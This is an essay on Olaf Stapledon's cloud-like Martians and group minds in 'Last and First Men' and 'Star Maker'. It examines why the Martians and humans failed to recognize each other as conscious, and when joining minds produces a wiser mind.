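# Olaf Stapledon's Martians, group minds and the failure to recognize alien minds

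## What are Stapledon's Martians, and how does a cloud think?

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was an English philosopher and novelist who wrote about minds very unlike human ones. In his first novel, *Last and First Men* (1930), each Martian is a greenish cloud of particles far smaller than bacteria. The particles communicate by radio and together make up one conscious individual. At times all the clouds on the planet join in a single mind. The Martians invade Earth and fight a later human species, the Second Men, and for a very long time neither side realizes that the other can think. The Martians' joint mind is not much wiser than its members, unlike some of the other group minds Stapledon imagined in this novel and in *Star Maker* (1937).

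Stapledon turned to fiction in his forties, after serving in the First World War and spending years studying and teaching philosophy. According to a short biography from the University of Liverpool, he joined the ambulance unit of the Society of Friends (the Quakers) in 1915 and drove ambulances under fire. France awarded him the Croix de Guerre. His biographer Robert Crossley, cited in the University of Liverpool's *Olaf Stapledon and the First World War*, reports that he tossed the medal into a drawer and never mentioned it in his writings about the war. He took a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925, with a thesis on "Meaning", and then taught the subject to adult students for many years. The SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* identifies two convictions in his 1929 book on ethics, both of which run through the Martian chapters: individuals need a community to fulfil themselves,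 and human faculties are hopelessly inadequate for finding the truth.

*Last and First Men* barely qualifies as a novel. It covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which ours is the first, and its plot is the rise and fall of civilizations. It has few significant characters, as Matthew De Abaitua remarks in The MIT Press Reader's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* (2026). Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, points out that its two forewords contradict each other. In the preface, Stapledon says in his own voice that the book is fiction and does not attempt prophecy, and he calls it "an essay in myth creation". By a true myth he means a story that expresses the highest admirations possible within a culture. The introduction is narrated by one of the Eighteenth Men, the last human species, who live on Neptune. This narrator insists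 that the history is true and that he is dictating it through the "docile but scarcely adequate brain" of a writer in Einstein's day.

Because of this device, everything the reader learns about the Martians comes from a narrator who already knows that they are conscious and confidently ranks them against several kinds of human being. The reader never has to work out whether the clouds think, unlike the people under them. Stapledon consulted three Liverpool professors about the science, then excused them from blame for his "many deliberate extravagances". The biology is best read as a careful thought experiment.

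### A body with no connecting parts

Stapledon describes that biology in the eighth chapter, *The Martians*, of the Standard Ebooks text. Mars at first had the same kind of life as Earth, including forests of slender plumes and hunters like gigantic grasshoppers. Then the planet lost much of its air and water, too fast for these creatures to adapt. Another form of life, until then little more than a rare virus in the airways of animals, benefited from the change. Its basic particles, which Stapledon calls subvital units, were far smaller than any virus on Earth. They lived in ponds that dried up every spring. Wind carried some of them off on grains of dust, and in the air they came to live on sunlight, chemicals from the dust and a trace of moisture.

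These units could still sense "ethereal vibrations", an ability that the ancestors of ordinary animals lost very early. In the physics of the time, the term meant electromagnetic radiation such as light and radio waves. The units could also transmit these vibrations. At first this did them no good, and when a unit divided, the two halves went their own ways. Later the offspring stayed in radio contact and began to act together, and later still whole groups stayed in contact with the groups that had split off from them. Each step produced a larger individual, with more specialized parts and a longer reach. The ordinary Martian, the cloudlet, developed this way.

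Stapledon explains the result by analogy with the technology of 1930. An animal on Earth has a "telephone" system, in which nerves physically connect every part of the body to a central exchange, the brain. The cloudlet instead has a crowd of moving "wireless stations". Each unit transmits and receives on wavelengths that suit its function, and it can drift freely as long as it stays within range. A single unit's signal is very feeble, but a large system of units can stay in contact with its wandering parts over a considerable distance.

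Groups of units serve as organs, so the thinking is not spread evenly through the mist. Some handle chemistry, some store water or the sun's energy, and others register pressure, temperature or light. Certain units act as a brain, receiving the messages that fill the cloudlet, comparing them, interpreting them in the light of past experience and sending out responses. If the cloudlet brushes against a cliff, its pressure-sensing units signal the contact. The brain units relate the signal to earlier collisions and reply on the wavelength to which the units responsible for movement respond. A cloud therefore thinks rather as an animal does, with specialized living matter that collects signals and answers them, though this matter isn't attached to anything. Stapledon does not explain why these signals should add up to one consciousness, but nobody has a settled explanation of that for nerves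 either.

Stapledon worked out the Martian eye in detail. Some units first evolved to carry minute globules of water. Later, millions of units could together hold a larger but still microscopic droplet, and eventually a scaffolding of units could support a lens of water as big as an ox's eye. Other units held themselves rigidly in place behind the lens, at its focal length, and served as a retina. A Martian can therefore make an eye, a telescope or a microscope when it wants one, mostly without thinking about how, much as a person focuses on a page.

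The units of a cloudlet coordinate by radio, but they use magnetism to act on physical objects. Some units can generate a field that attracts or repels their neighbors, which gives the cloud a changeable outline, a surface that resists, and a consistency between smoke and thin jelly. When masses of units repel one another, the cloud can push against a wall. A unit's magnetic field has a much shorter range than its radio signal, and Stapledon bases the Martians' three formations on that difference. In "open order" the cloudlets float far apart and move independently, but they stay in radio contact and often share one consciousness. They can also gather into a denser, less vulnerable corporate cloud. At their most concentrated they form a cloud-jelly, which can crush a house or do very delicate work. The whole population moves as a single body only in this state.

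The number of Martians in the sky therefore depends on whether one counts bodies or minds, because a thousand cloudlets in open formation may share one mind.

During the first landing on Earth, some villagers send a radio warning to the next town on a narrow beam, which happens to pass through the invading cloud. The cloud halts, its outline turns ragged, and pieces of it blow away on the wind. It draws itself together again almost as soon as the message ends. Stapledon explains in the following chapter, *Earth and Mars* (also from Standard Ebooks), that human radio interferes with the radiation by which the Martians hold themselves together.

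### Falling apart and waking up

Most units can live alone, like airborne bacteria. If one loses touch with the cloudlet, it goes back to a simple life until the cloudlet's radiation takes control of it again. A Martian's individuality is therefore looser than a human being's. This lets the Martians cross space by dissolving into separate units, riding on the pressure of sunlight and re-forming as cloudlets above the Earth. It also exposes them to a plague that Stapledon compares to cancer. The affected units stop responding to radiation, multiply without restraint and live off the healthy ones, and the cloudlet dies. In both cases, the units survive at least for a while without the individual they made up.

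The Martian race as a whole can also become one individual, but it is normally a population, whereas a cloudlet is normally one individual and seldom breaks down into a swarm. In a public crisis each cloudlet suddenly wakes as the mind of the whole race. It perceives through the senses of all the others and interprets what it perceives by their common experience. Stapledon says this happens "rather seldom" in one passage and "so frequently" in another. He likens the race to a disciplined army of free individuals who accept orders, except that no army ever wakes up as one person. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines *group mind* as a collective intelligence composed of individual ones, and its earliest citation is Stapledon's sentence about the three formations.

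### The public mind

The public mind that wakes on these occasions does not impress the narrator, who also calls it the super-mind or super-individual. It only pools the perceptions, thoughts and wishes of the cloudlets. It has far more information than any one Martian but no better judgment. The Martians are almost free of selfishness and completely loyal to it, though it exceeds them, as Stapledon puts it, only "in mere bulk".

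Part of the trouble is that the cloudlets are nearly identical in character, so they get along because they have little to disagree about. Combining a million of them adds a million views of the landscape but hardly any new opinions. The design may also be at fault, though Stapledon doesn't say so. Some units in a cloudlet's brain only interpret what the other units report, but he mentions no cloudlets that do this for the race.

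The public mind was also shaped by its origin in a military emergency. In the remote past several Martian races were at war, and one of them achieved such close radio contact that it could act as a single body. It exterminated the rest. Despite all that the public mind learned afterwards, "it remained at heart a military mind". Stapledon places its temperament somewhere between that of a field marshal and that of the God of the ancient Hebrews. Readers who know about the ambulance unit may connect it with this judgment, but Stapledon does not do so in the chapter.

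The cloudlets censor themselves. A Martian condemns or ignores any of its own thoughts that would not fit into the public mind. It still has such thoughts at the edge of awareness, sometimes as an almost continuous critical commentary on its respectable experience, and it takes fright when it happens to notice one.

This helps to explain how a mind composed of all the Martians can know less than some of them do. The public mind absorbs only what is traditional and easy to take in. A new idea begins with one cloudlet, passes privately to others, and enters the public mind when most of the members already have it. The public mind is ahead of its members only in social, military and economic organization. It lags in everything else, including the question of what can be conscious. The Martians hold a doctrine on that question that will do great damage once they meet human beings.

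Stapledon calls this creature "Leviathan endowed with consciousness", after an English philosopher he doesn't name, plainly Thomas Hobbes. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes the state as an "artificial man", a figure of speech for a group in which only the individual people think. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, counsellors are its memory, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each member do its duty. Sedition is its sickness and civil war is its death.

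Stapledon's Martians can form a single group mind. A Martian needs neither reward nor punishment to act with the others, since in a crisis it shares the will of the whole. This makes the public mind much harder to resist than any government, but unity has not made it wiser. The SF Encyclopedia's *Hive Minds* treats the group minds of Stapledon's two novels as an image of "transcendental social harmony". That description suits the racial mind of the Eighteenth Men far better than the Martian mind, which achieves harmony but loses the Martians' best thoughts.

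### One planet, one mind?

Stapledon limits the reach of a Martian mind by the strength of its signals. He does not discuss their speed, so the following estimates are not his. NASA's *Mars Facts* gives the planet's radius as 3,390 kilometers, so a signal between cloudlets on opposite sides of Mars would travel about 10,650 kilometers around the planet. At the speed of light, a radio signal covers this distance in roughly 0.04 seconds, if the clouds that relay it add no delay. NASA's *Mars Relay Network* puts Earth between 54.6 and 400.2 million kilometers from Mars, so a signal between the planets takes from about 3 to about 22 minutes, which is at least about 5,000 times as long.

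Cloudlets on opposite sides of Mars can exchange a question and answer in less than a tenth of a second, faster than a person reacts to a flash of light. Cloudlets all over the planet could therefore perceive an event, share what they perceived and respond together while it was still happening. Between Mars and Earth, the same exchange takes 6 to 45 minutes. In the first invasion, the cloud-jelly seizes a party of young men before they have retreated three paces. If it had needed to consult Mars first, they would have had time to get well down the valley. Martians on Earth would have to perceive and decide among themselves hundreds of times before a single reply came from Mars. They would soon be exchanging news with the Martians at home rather than sharing their thoughts.

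The plot is consistent with this, whatever Stapledon intended. The first invading army keeps its own unity of consciousness and afterwards has much to "report at home", which would be unnecessary if the Martians at home had shared its thoughts. When the Martians later settle on Earth, the colony has its own public mind, a "colonial super-individual". The colony's members begin to question the old beliefs, and its public mind sends some of them to Mars to ask for help against their own movement, though a single mind would have known about the problem without messengers.

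The delay can explain why there are two minds, but not why they come to differ. The colony's public mind starts out with the same obsessions as the one at home, and Stapledon traces the change to what individual colonists discover on Earth. The delay also doesn't rule out a single, very slow mind spread over both planets, with each thought taking hours. Such a mind would have to give up quick, coordinated action, which Stapledon calls the most successful faculty of Martian life. The home planet never gives it up. Mars destroys the colony's public mind while it lies in a kind of trance, slowly turning into something better, and then sends new colonists. It does this several more times over the next three hundred thousand years.

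## Why did the Martians and the Second Men fail to see each other as minds?

The war lasted about 350,000 years, and the colonies that Mars kept destroying belong to its later part. The Second Men realized that the clouds were intelligent only after a long series of invasions, and the Martians who stayed on Mars never accepted that human beings were intelligent.

### The Martian argument

The Martians had long believed that only a body made of units directly sensitive to radiation could be conscious. An animal whose parts work by touching one another was, in their view, too crude to experience anything. In the ninth chapter of the Standard Ebooks text, the first raiders apply this belief to the people they have met. Their reasoning comes to this:

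1. Only a system of units directly sensitive to radiation can be conscious.
2. The bipeds on Earth are not directly sensitive to radiation.
3. Therefore the bipeds are not conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The raiders based the second premise on crude experiments. They had pulled people apart and found that this killed them, whereas a cloud can survive coming apart. They had also noticed that sunlight affects human eyes, but because this was only a chemical reaction, they decided that it showed "no really direct sensitivity". That judgment suited their argument, but it disregarded the fact that humans can see.

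The Martians had never tested the first premise fairly. Mars once had solid-bodied hunters, cunning enough to dominate the planet almost as early humans dominated the wild on Earth. As the climate dried, the clouds exterminated nearly all the animals of this type, which is partly why every mind the Martians knew was a cloud. The raiders remarked that human beings resembled the prehistoric animals of Mars.

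They also brought home some awkward observations. Earth had buildings, often with bipeds inside them. Its air was full of radio signals, and someone had apparently aimed a concentrated beam at the invading cloud. The Martians reported that they had punished this attack by destroying buildings and bipeds. The first beam was the villagers' warning to the next town, so the Martians seem to have mistaken a call to evacuate for an attack.

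The Martians explained all this without giving up their premise, by supposing that a hidden intelligence on Earth was using the bipeds as tools. They looked for it first in the clouds, but found that Earth's clouds did not respond to radiation. During the second invasion, some years later, they discovered the radio transmitters and concluded that these were the minds they were looking for. They thought poorly of these minds, which could not move, sent crude signals, and seemed to have accomplished nothing except gaining control of the animals that tended them.

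Given the premise, this was a sensible theory. It explained where the signals came from and why bipeds gathered around the machines. It also attributed any intelligent human behavior to the transmitters, so no such behavior could count against it. The Martians could still have tested the theory, though Stapledon mentions none who did. If the transmitters were directing the bipeds, people should have stopped acting with any purpose wherever the invaders had wrecked the machines.

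### Guilt and diamonds

The Martians held on to the premise for reasons that had little to do with evidence, which Stapledon gives in the eighth chapter of the Standard Ebooks text. The race that exterminated all the other Martian races had enjoyed doing it. As the victors became more civilized and kinder, the memory troubled them. They persuaded themselves that they were so much more admirable than their victims that the killing had been a sacred duty.

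Their old belief about consciousness could not justify this, since the victims were radiating clouds as well. The victors had won the war through their unity. They needed a scale on which they ranked higher, so they decided that an organism's worth depended on how complex and unified its radiation was.

Over the centuries the doctrine became cruder. At first the Martians treated radiation as an infallible sign of mind, and the complexity of the radiation as an infallible measure of worth. Later they stopped distinguishing between radiation and mind, and believed that organized radiation itself had worth. This made the error much harder to correct. While they saw radiation only as a sign of mind, they might still have discovered a mind that didn't radiate. By the time they reached Earth, they had so equated the two that an animal that thought without radiating was close to a contradiction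 in terms.

The diamond cult grew out of the same obsession. The Martians knew that solid matter is rigid because its atoms, which are tiny electromagnetic systems, lock together. They were strongest when they packed into a nearly solid jelly, but holding that form exhausted them. Rigidity therefore gained the kind of prestige among them that breath and spirit had among early humans. They revered hard crystals, and diamonds most of all, for their extreme hardness and remarkable effects on light. They displayed every known diamond on Mars in the sun, on the pinnacles of sacred buildings. They invaded Earth partly because they thought it might have diamonds that nobody was treating properly.

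The Second Men put diamonds in cutting tools and wore them as badges of office. While sacking a town, the Martians came upon its mayor, who was in charge of the evacuation and wore a large diamond between her breasts. They took the diamond for a cattle tag. The badge was good evidence that human beings had a government, but the Martians considered it sacrilege and from then on fought the war as a crusade.

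### What the Second Men made of the clouds

The Second Men had no such doctrine to protect, but they also failed to recognize the Martians as minds. Those who saw the first cloudlets thought they looked alive, rather like amoebas under a microscope. After the raid, some people joked that anything so vindictive must be conscious, but no one took the idea seriously. Some thought the clouds were a freak physical phenomenon. Others suggested swarms of bacteria, which was a fair guess about the individual units but missed that together they formed a mind. Their ignorance bothered this scientific people so much that many openly hoped for another invasion, despite the deaths, so that they could study the clouds properly.

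The second invasion lasted a few months. The Martians stripped whole countries of leaves, flattened cities and carried off water, until the Second Men learned to kill them with artificial lightning. The Martians had taken plenty of water and plants long before then, but they stayed to rescue the diamonds. The last of them used their remaining strength to carry the stones to the mountaintops, and died there.

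Years later, climbers found the diamonds arranged in rows along the edges of the rocks. An accident of physics could not have picked out the diamonds, removed them from their settings and lined them up, so the Second Men began to accept that the clouds had been conscious and had acted on purpose. But jackdaws also collect shiny things, and the Second Men concluded that the clouds were about as intelligent as jackdaws. The rows were the remains of a religious rite, but the Second Men had no way to find this out because every cloud was dead.

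The best evidence that the Martian clouds had minds was that they had crossed space, but the Second Men learned only slowly that their enemy came from Mars, a planet they despised. If they had known this from the start, they could hardly have compared the clouds to birds.

Four centuries later the clouds came back, and both sides repeated their mistakes. More invasions followed at irregular intervals for fifty thousand years. Each time, the Martians arrived with a defense against whatever weapon had beaten them last. This was much better evidence of intelligence than the diamonds, and it gradually convinced the Second Men that their enemy was intelligent. Bacteria also become resistant to poisons, but only because some survive and multiply, and in the early invasions the defenders killed every cloud that stayed to fight. An enemy that returns after four hundred years with a defense against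 artificial lightning must have found out what went wrong and planned for it. Stapledon doesn't spell this out, but it is the natural explanation for why the Second Men changed their minds.

The Second Men then tried to make peace, but their envoys had to be human, and the Martians thought humans were the transmitters' cattle. The Martians either ignored the envoys or killed them.

Stapledon mentions no attempt to negotiate by radio. To the Martians, such an offer would at least have seemed to come from a being they considered intelligent. It might still have failed, because they despised that being and were trying to destroy it, and powerful signals at close range had tortured the first raiders.

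### The comparison with Wells

In Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), people recognize the Martians as intelligent almost at once. A huge cylinder lands in Surrey, its lid begins to unscrew, and the astronomer Ogilvy realizes that somebody is inside. In the fifth chapter, "The Heat-Ray," Ogilvy and several others have decided that the Martians are intelligent despite their repulsive appearance. They approach with a white flag to show that humans are intelligent too, and the Martians burn them to death.

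In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021), Crossley says the book was one of only two of Wells's scientific romances that Stapledon admitted to having read when he first wrote to Wells in 1931. Wells replied rudely that *Last and First Men* owed nothing to his writings.

The scholar Robert Shelton compared Wells's and Stapledon's Martian invasions in an article summarized in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1984). Wells's readers know the Martians only by their actions, so, like the people in the story, they cannot tell whether the Martians misunderstood the white flag or understood it and didn't care. Stapledon tells his readers almost everything about the invaders, and Shelton argues that the puzzle for them is how the Martians and the Second Men will ever come to know each other.

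The two sides failed to recognize each other for different reasons. The Second Men lacked information, and each invasion gave them more of it. The Martians had plenty of information from the first day, but to use it they would have had to question a belief that eased their conscience about a massacre.

Shelton also points out that Stapledon upsets Wells's hierarchy of Martians above humans and humans above microbes by turning his Martians into invading microbes. When a cloud died, its subvital units scattered and infected human lungs as a virus, so a plague followed each victory. After the second invasion, the generations that had breathed in the dust aged into invalids. Despite protests from the young, they decided that anyone who could no longer work competently should commit suicide so that the healthy few could rebuild. Their descendants had to make the same choice after later invasions.

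According to Shelton, characters in both books who try to learn about the other side unexpectedly learn about themselves. Stapledon's Martians did so only after they had come to live on Earth.

### The colonists find out

Just over fifty thousand years after the first raid, the Martians settled permanently on the Antarctic tableland and overran Australasia and South Africa. Some of their explorers then realized that the bipeds were the planet's intelligent beings. The other colonists avoided the idea for as long as they could, but eventually it gripped them all.

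The colonists were also learning about themselves. Martians acting as individuals had done all the research on Earth and had even built the colony's society. The colony's public mind had inspired only the diamond crusade and the campaign against the transmitters. The colonists concluded that what made their species valuable was its mentality, which they had confused with radiation since their civilization began. They began to study the mind, clumsily but sincerely.

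When the Martian colonists discovered that the Second Men were conscious and intelligent, they at first became more hostile to them. Stapledon connects this with the colonists' loyalty to the Martian race, which they still felt to be one flesh and one mind. Another intelligent species may also have threatened their position in a way that cattle could not. Stapledon thinks the colonists might in time have come to see worth in minds unlike their own, but he calls this a further leap that was at first far beyond them.

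The Martians and the Second Men never had long enough together, because each time Mars destroyed a colony and sent another, the new colonists had to discover again that human beings had minds. The last colony is the only one in which Stapledon mentions Martians who considered living in harmony with human beings, and though there were many, they were still only toying with the idea.

Relations had improved in practice long before that. After a few centuries of constant war, the Second Men kept the colonists out of their remaining territory with barriers of high-power electric current. From the second millennium onward the two species mostly left each other alone, apart from occasional revivals of the crusade. When human scientists finally worked out how a Martian body functions, they were relieved to find that it fitted their science, and that the Martians, though very able in some fields,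 did not have especially fine minds.

The peace failed when the Second Men's society broke down. War had permanently damaged their health. They had also tried to experience their own disaster as beautiful, and as they slowly realized they could not, they lost their pleasure in everything else. They split into nations and raided one another. The public mind of Mars, also outraged that its colonists were considering peace, saw its opportunity and ordered a new crusade. The colonists gave up their tentative pacifism and fought ruthlessly to prove their loyalty.

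When the war was going badly, a human bacteriologist announced a virus that would kill both the Martians and the whole human race. The Second Men used it immediately, without discussing whether they should, and everyone applauded. Within a few months the Martian colony was gone and Mars was dying. A handful of people survived in the tropics, and their descendants lived in a kind of stupor for about thirty million years.

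The Second Men had known for hundreds of thousands of years that the Martians could think. They still exterminated the Martians, even though they expected to die as a result.

### How much of the war was a misunderstanding?

The Martians would probably have come to Earth whatever they believed about its inhabitants. Mars was dry and little could grow there, and Stapledon says that the need for water and plants finally persuaded them to make the voyage. Wells's Martians also come because their planet is dying. Wells compares them to the European settlers who made war on the Tasmanians, whose "human likeness" did not save them.

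Even so, the two species in Stapledon's story could have struck a bargain. The water that the Martians took in the second invasion made no real difference to Earth. The loss of vegetation caused a famine, but the Second Men could have agreed to supply crops without stripping whole countries bare. They could also have given up the diamonds with little loss. They were willing to negotiate once they knew there was someone to negotiate with, but their envoys failed because the Martians took them for livestock.

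The Martians' beliefs also made each invasion longer and bloodier for both sides than collecting water required. They always stayed to crusade after they had enough water, which gave the Second Men time to find a new weapon and destroy a large part of the Martian army with it.

It is harder to say whether the Martians would have bargained if they had recognized human minds from the beginning. Stapledon says they could not conceive of owing anything to beings outside their own system of radiation. Stronger evidence that they would not have bargained is that they massacred rival Martian races who met their own test for consciousness.

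Stapledon returns to the problem in the twelfth chapter (Standard Ebooks edition), where human beings are the invaders. The Fifth Men, the fifth human species, learn that the moon will fall and make Earth uninhabitable. To prepare Venus as a new home, they begin splitting its ocean into hydrogen and oxygen. Several of their ships explode. Another crew hauls up a sounding line with a riveted metal sphere hooked to it, and the sphere explodes against the hull. The Fifth Men conclude at once that something intelligent lives in the ocean and objects to losing its water.

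The Fifth Men try to communicate with the natives and fail. They question their right to be there, and the narrator compares their crime to the Martian invasion. They consider that the natives might be superior in ways they cannot detect, but decide that one could say the same of jellyfish. As far as they can judge, they are the higher species. The natives also live on radioactive elements that are running out, so they will die eventually anyway, and oxygen from the human machines is already poisoning them. The Fifth Men send submarines to kill every native animal in the ocean, and learn to admire the inhabitants as they do so.

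The Fifth Men recognized the Venerians as intelligent almost immediately but still killed them all, because they believed their own species would die out if they stopped taking what they needed from the ocean, and taking it killed everything that lived there. The Martians and the Second Men did not face that choice. They shared the Earth, separated by an electric fence, for three hundred thousand years, much of that time in peace.

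## When does joining minds make a better mind?

After the Martians died out, the lung plague that their subvital units caused slowly turned into a partnership. In the ninth chapter of the Standard Ebooks text, certain mammals adapted to the infection, then came to need it, and gained some of the Martians' unusual powers in return. Later human species put the units into their own brains to give themselves telepathy. Stapledon usually puts that word in quotation marks because he means a kind of radio between brains.

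The eleventh chapter, titled *Man Remakes Himself* in the Standard Ebooks edition, describes the first attempt. The Third Men had grown a gigantic human brain in a concrete turret some forty feet across. After about three thousand years, this Great Brain designed roughly ten thousand others, the Fourth Men, and added a specially bred strain of Martian units to their brain cells and its own. The Great Brains could now confer from mountaintops, deserts and the ocean floor, each specialized for its place and its work. Another three thousand years later, their research stalled. They all wanted knowledge and nothing else, and they cared no more for one another than for calculating machines. They eventually decided that they mainly lacked a feeling for the other things natural humans valued, such as love, art and the use of their bodies, and none of the ten thousand could supply it.

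The Great Brains also put Martian units into the nervous systems of an unusually suggestible human stock, which let them control these people's wills from a great distance. An army of these slaves killed almost all the other Third Men. The Great Brains used the same link to consult each other as equals and to overrule weaker minds completely.

They took more care with the Fifth Men, whom they designed as their successors. Martian units gathered in the brain cells of these people as they grew, but each person could shut out other people's radiation, wholly or in part, so that nobody would become "a mere resonator of the herd". The Fifth Men had ten billion separate minds and no group mind. Everyone knew of everyone else at least as a face or a name, and when two people disagreed, they could compare their thoughts until they found where the difference began. Stapledon himself contrasts this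 with Martian union, which worked mainly by removing the differences between individuals, whereas telepathy among the Fifth Men multiplied such differences and gave each person the benefit of them.

Standard Ebooks' *Humanity on Venus* relates that after the move to Venus, the Martian units began to multiply unchecked in weakened human bodies and caused a "cancer" of the nervous system, much like the disease that killed cloudlets on Mars. A new variety of human without the units recovered its sanity but lost its telepathy. Hundreds of millions of years later, when the units were long extinct, the Sixteenth Men restored telepathy with similar synthetic molecules.

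### Ninety-six people and one mind

Stapledon's Sixteenth Men were telepathic and unselfish, but they could not work out what time is or how the mind relates to the world. They also could not reconcile their loyalty to life with a growing wish to stand back and admire the whole struggle, death included. They concluded that a single brain could go no further, so they spent a hundred million years developing a species whose brains could fuse. This species, the Seventeenth Men, had subtle flaws and soon designed the Eighteenth.

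In *The Last Men*, the fifteenth chapter of the Standard Ebooks edition, the designers spread the new mind over many brains linked by radiation because an individual brain could not safely exceed a certain weight. At times each brain would act as a node in a system of radiation that formed the physical basis of one mind. The designers knew of only one precedent, the public mind of Mars, and knew it had failed to rise above the Martians. They avoided the same failure, partly by luck, by starting with a small group of people who were unlike one another.

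Each group has ninety-six members. The two old sexes have split into many sub-sexes with different temperaments, which the narrator can only suggest by listing human types such as the mystical, the placid and the highly strung. Every member's brain has an extra organ whose form and function depend on the member's sub-sex. The organ is useless by itself, and the group mind appears only when all ninety-six work at once. The species' ordinary brain tissue already lets individuals share experiences, but the group mind goes further. Sex within the group matters because it produces the intimacy that the union requires. Members rarely leave in less than ten thousand years. Over time a group may replace all its members and remain the same mind, with the newcomers' memories added.

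While the group mind is awake, its members carry on with their work and even their conversations, in what the narrator calls "a profound absentmindedness". If an emergency calls one of them back, the experience usually ends for everyone. Group minds also socialize with each other as persons, each with its own character.

The racial mind is made of group minds that specialize in different functions, as people do within each group. The species numbers a million million, enough for about ten billion groups, and on very rare occasions they all join in a single mind. Each person then finds that every body on the planet is his own. He sees through all eyes and feels the ground through all feet. He regards the group minds with a mixture of contempt, sympathy and reverence, as one might watch the cells of one's own brain.

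Some of what the narrator perceives as part of the racial mind is what a planet full of observers would get by pooling their views. Two eyes judge distance because they look from slightly different places. The racial mind likewise sees the sun and planets in depth by combining views from observatories on opposite sides of Neptune, and some of the constellations by comparing views from along Neptune's orbit. A Martian public mind could presumably have done something similar. But the racial mind also understands time, mind and the purpose of striving, as the Sixteenth Men had wanted to, in ways the narrator says he can't convey. He does report how it changes the Last Men's attitude to the third of these problems. As individuals, they still dread that the universe may never achieve what it seems capable of, but as the racial mind they can accept that failure while still wanting the achievement.

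Afterwards they remember little. They recall great beauty, a glimpse of evil that they could not now bear to imagine, and an experience of time that seems impossible to them. The first racial awakening lasted only one circuit of Neptune's moon, yet during it the species' entire past felt like personal memory, and everything since the birth of the oldest living person felt like the present. They cannot see how a mind could experience as present a time when it did not exist. They still remember what the experience implied for their conduct, and they act on it, like an artist finishing a picture after the inspiration has gone.

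### Flocks, swarms and partners

In *Star Maker* (1937), an Englishman on a hill at night leaves his body and travels through space and time, entering the minds of creatures on other worlds. Other travelers join him, and together they try to find out what, if anything, made the cosmos and what part community plays in it.

Several of the worlds they visit have composite minds. In the text at Faded Page (2020), Stapledon describes some large planets where enormous tides make flight useful to intelligent creatures, but gravity is too strong for anything with a big enough brain to fly. Intelligence there takes the form of a flock of creatures no bigger than sparrows that share one mind. Radio waves unite them as long as they stay within about a cubic mile, and each bird serves as a specialized center in the common brain. If a storm carries a bird off, it is left with only reflexes, all directed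 at getting back.

A flock is about as wise as a human being. It can be angry, in love or foolish, so joining its members has produced an ordinary sort of person. Its individuality is fragile. Two flocks may fly through each other in courtship, apparently without losing their identities, but a neighbor's radio can invade a flock and break up its mind. Flocks therefore value a coherent self more than humans do and guard it more carefully.

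The insect-like swarms live on planets so large that no mobile creature can be bigger than a beetle. A swarm occupies a nest of about an acre, and its members act like different types of nerve cell. The swarm's mind no longer notices farming or routine industry, just as people do not notice their digestion. The insects do this work consciously but don't understand what it is for. They die and are replaced, but the swarm lives on, and its memories fade back to a time before it was fully intelligent. Stapledon doesn't say whether the insects get anything from belonging to such a mind, and nothing he mentions suggests that they share its thoughts as the Last Men share those of their group mind.

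The symbiotic race begins as two hostile species, the fish-like ichthyoids and the spider-like arachnoids. In *More Worlds*, the novel's seventh chapter, they nearly exterminate one another in the coastal shallows, although they hardly compete for food. One of the arachnoids' staple foods is a parasite of the ichthyoids, so both would gain from cooperating. Some of the less aggressive varieties discover this, and arachnoids begin to ride on ichthyoids. Over the ages their bodies adapt until the rider fits into a hollow behind the ichthyoid's skull. The two exchange hormones through a membrane, which allows the arachnoid to live underwater. At puberty each individual looks for a partner of the other species and stays with it for life, apart from brief matings with its own kind.

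These couples remain two minds. In creative work, one partner usually supplies most of the originality and the other most of the criticism, and couples nearly always sign their books together. The arrangement breaks down when the arachnoids discover fire on dry land and build an industry in which the ichthyoids can take little part. Many couples separate and replace the missing hormones with drugs, but they find no substitute for the mental partnership, and many fall ill. War follows, and the most determined arachnoids poison the ocean. The survivors deliberately rebuild the partnership with chemical treatment in infancy and a ritual of mutual hypnosis. They also give both species work that suits them. They develop telepathy only later, and with it the first fragments of a mind that includes the whole race.

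Each traveler also gains the memories of all the others. The Englishman starts to use "I" for the whole company, though he mostly keeps "we" so that readers will not picture a lone explorer. He says that they were united in what they knew but still felt affection for each other as separate individuals. In the eighth chapter of the Faded Page text, he asks whether many minds had become one or many minds were having identical experiences. He doesn't know, and suspects that the question is meaningless.

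### Why the members have to differ

Stapledon never states a general rule, but his cases suggest that joining minds improves them when the members stay different and can criticize one another and themselves. When the members are alike, or the union makes them alike, the joint mind is larger but not much wiser. The cloudlets censor their own best thoughts, while each symbiotic partner has the other to criticize it. The Great Brains qualify the rule. They had different jobs and senses but the same narrow interests, so the differences that matter are in temperament and in what the members care about.

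The size of the group also matters. Among the "Echinoderms" of *Star Maker*, who live in tribes and raise their children in common, a tribe stays healthy only while everyone is at least a friend of a friend's friend. In larger tribes people can forget that they are persons, and in the artificial super-tribes, which correspond to nations and classes, a slogan is enough to stop them thinking. The Last Men's groups of ninety-six put a circle of close acquaintances between the person and the species, which the Martians lacked.

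A simple calculation, not Stapledon's, illustrates why likeness is such a handicap. Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average 60.6 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is roughly two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time. If the judges always vote together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one judge. If they belong to three independent factions of similar size that vote as blocks, the majority is right about 65% of the time, because there are effectively only three votes.

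The cloudlets are like the identical judges when their shared doctrine already answers a question, such as whether an animal can think. Pooling judgments can even make a group less accurate than its members. If independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time.

The calculation leaves out what Stapledon cared about most, which is that his group minds have thoughts none of their members could have had. Judges only choose between answers that somebody has already given them. Ninety-five judges also vote nearly as well as 101, whereas ninety-five of the Last Men's special organs produce no group mind at all. The arithmetic gives a good reason to expect better decisions from varied members, but no reason to expect a new consciousness, since a jury can have an excellent record without being a conscious being. Stapledon's support for a new consciousness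 is the analogy with brain cells and the word of a narrator who belongs to the group mind he praises.

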